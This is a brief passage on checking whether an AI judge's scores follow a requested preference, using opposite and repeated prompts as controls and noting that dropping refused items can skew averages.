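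The opposite instruction moves the gap by the same amount in the other direction, which suggests that the judge is responding to the requested preference and not just to an extra sentence in the prompt. If repeating the neutral prompt moves the gap by only 0.1, a shift of 1.0 is well beyond noise. Refusals could still distort the comparison. If the judge refused to score A's ten weakest answers and the researcher dropped them, A's average would rise even though the scores of its other answers had not changed.
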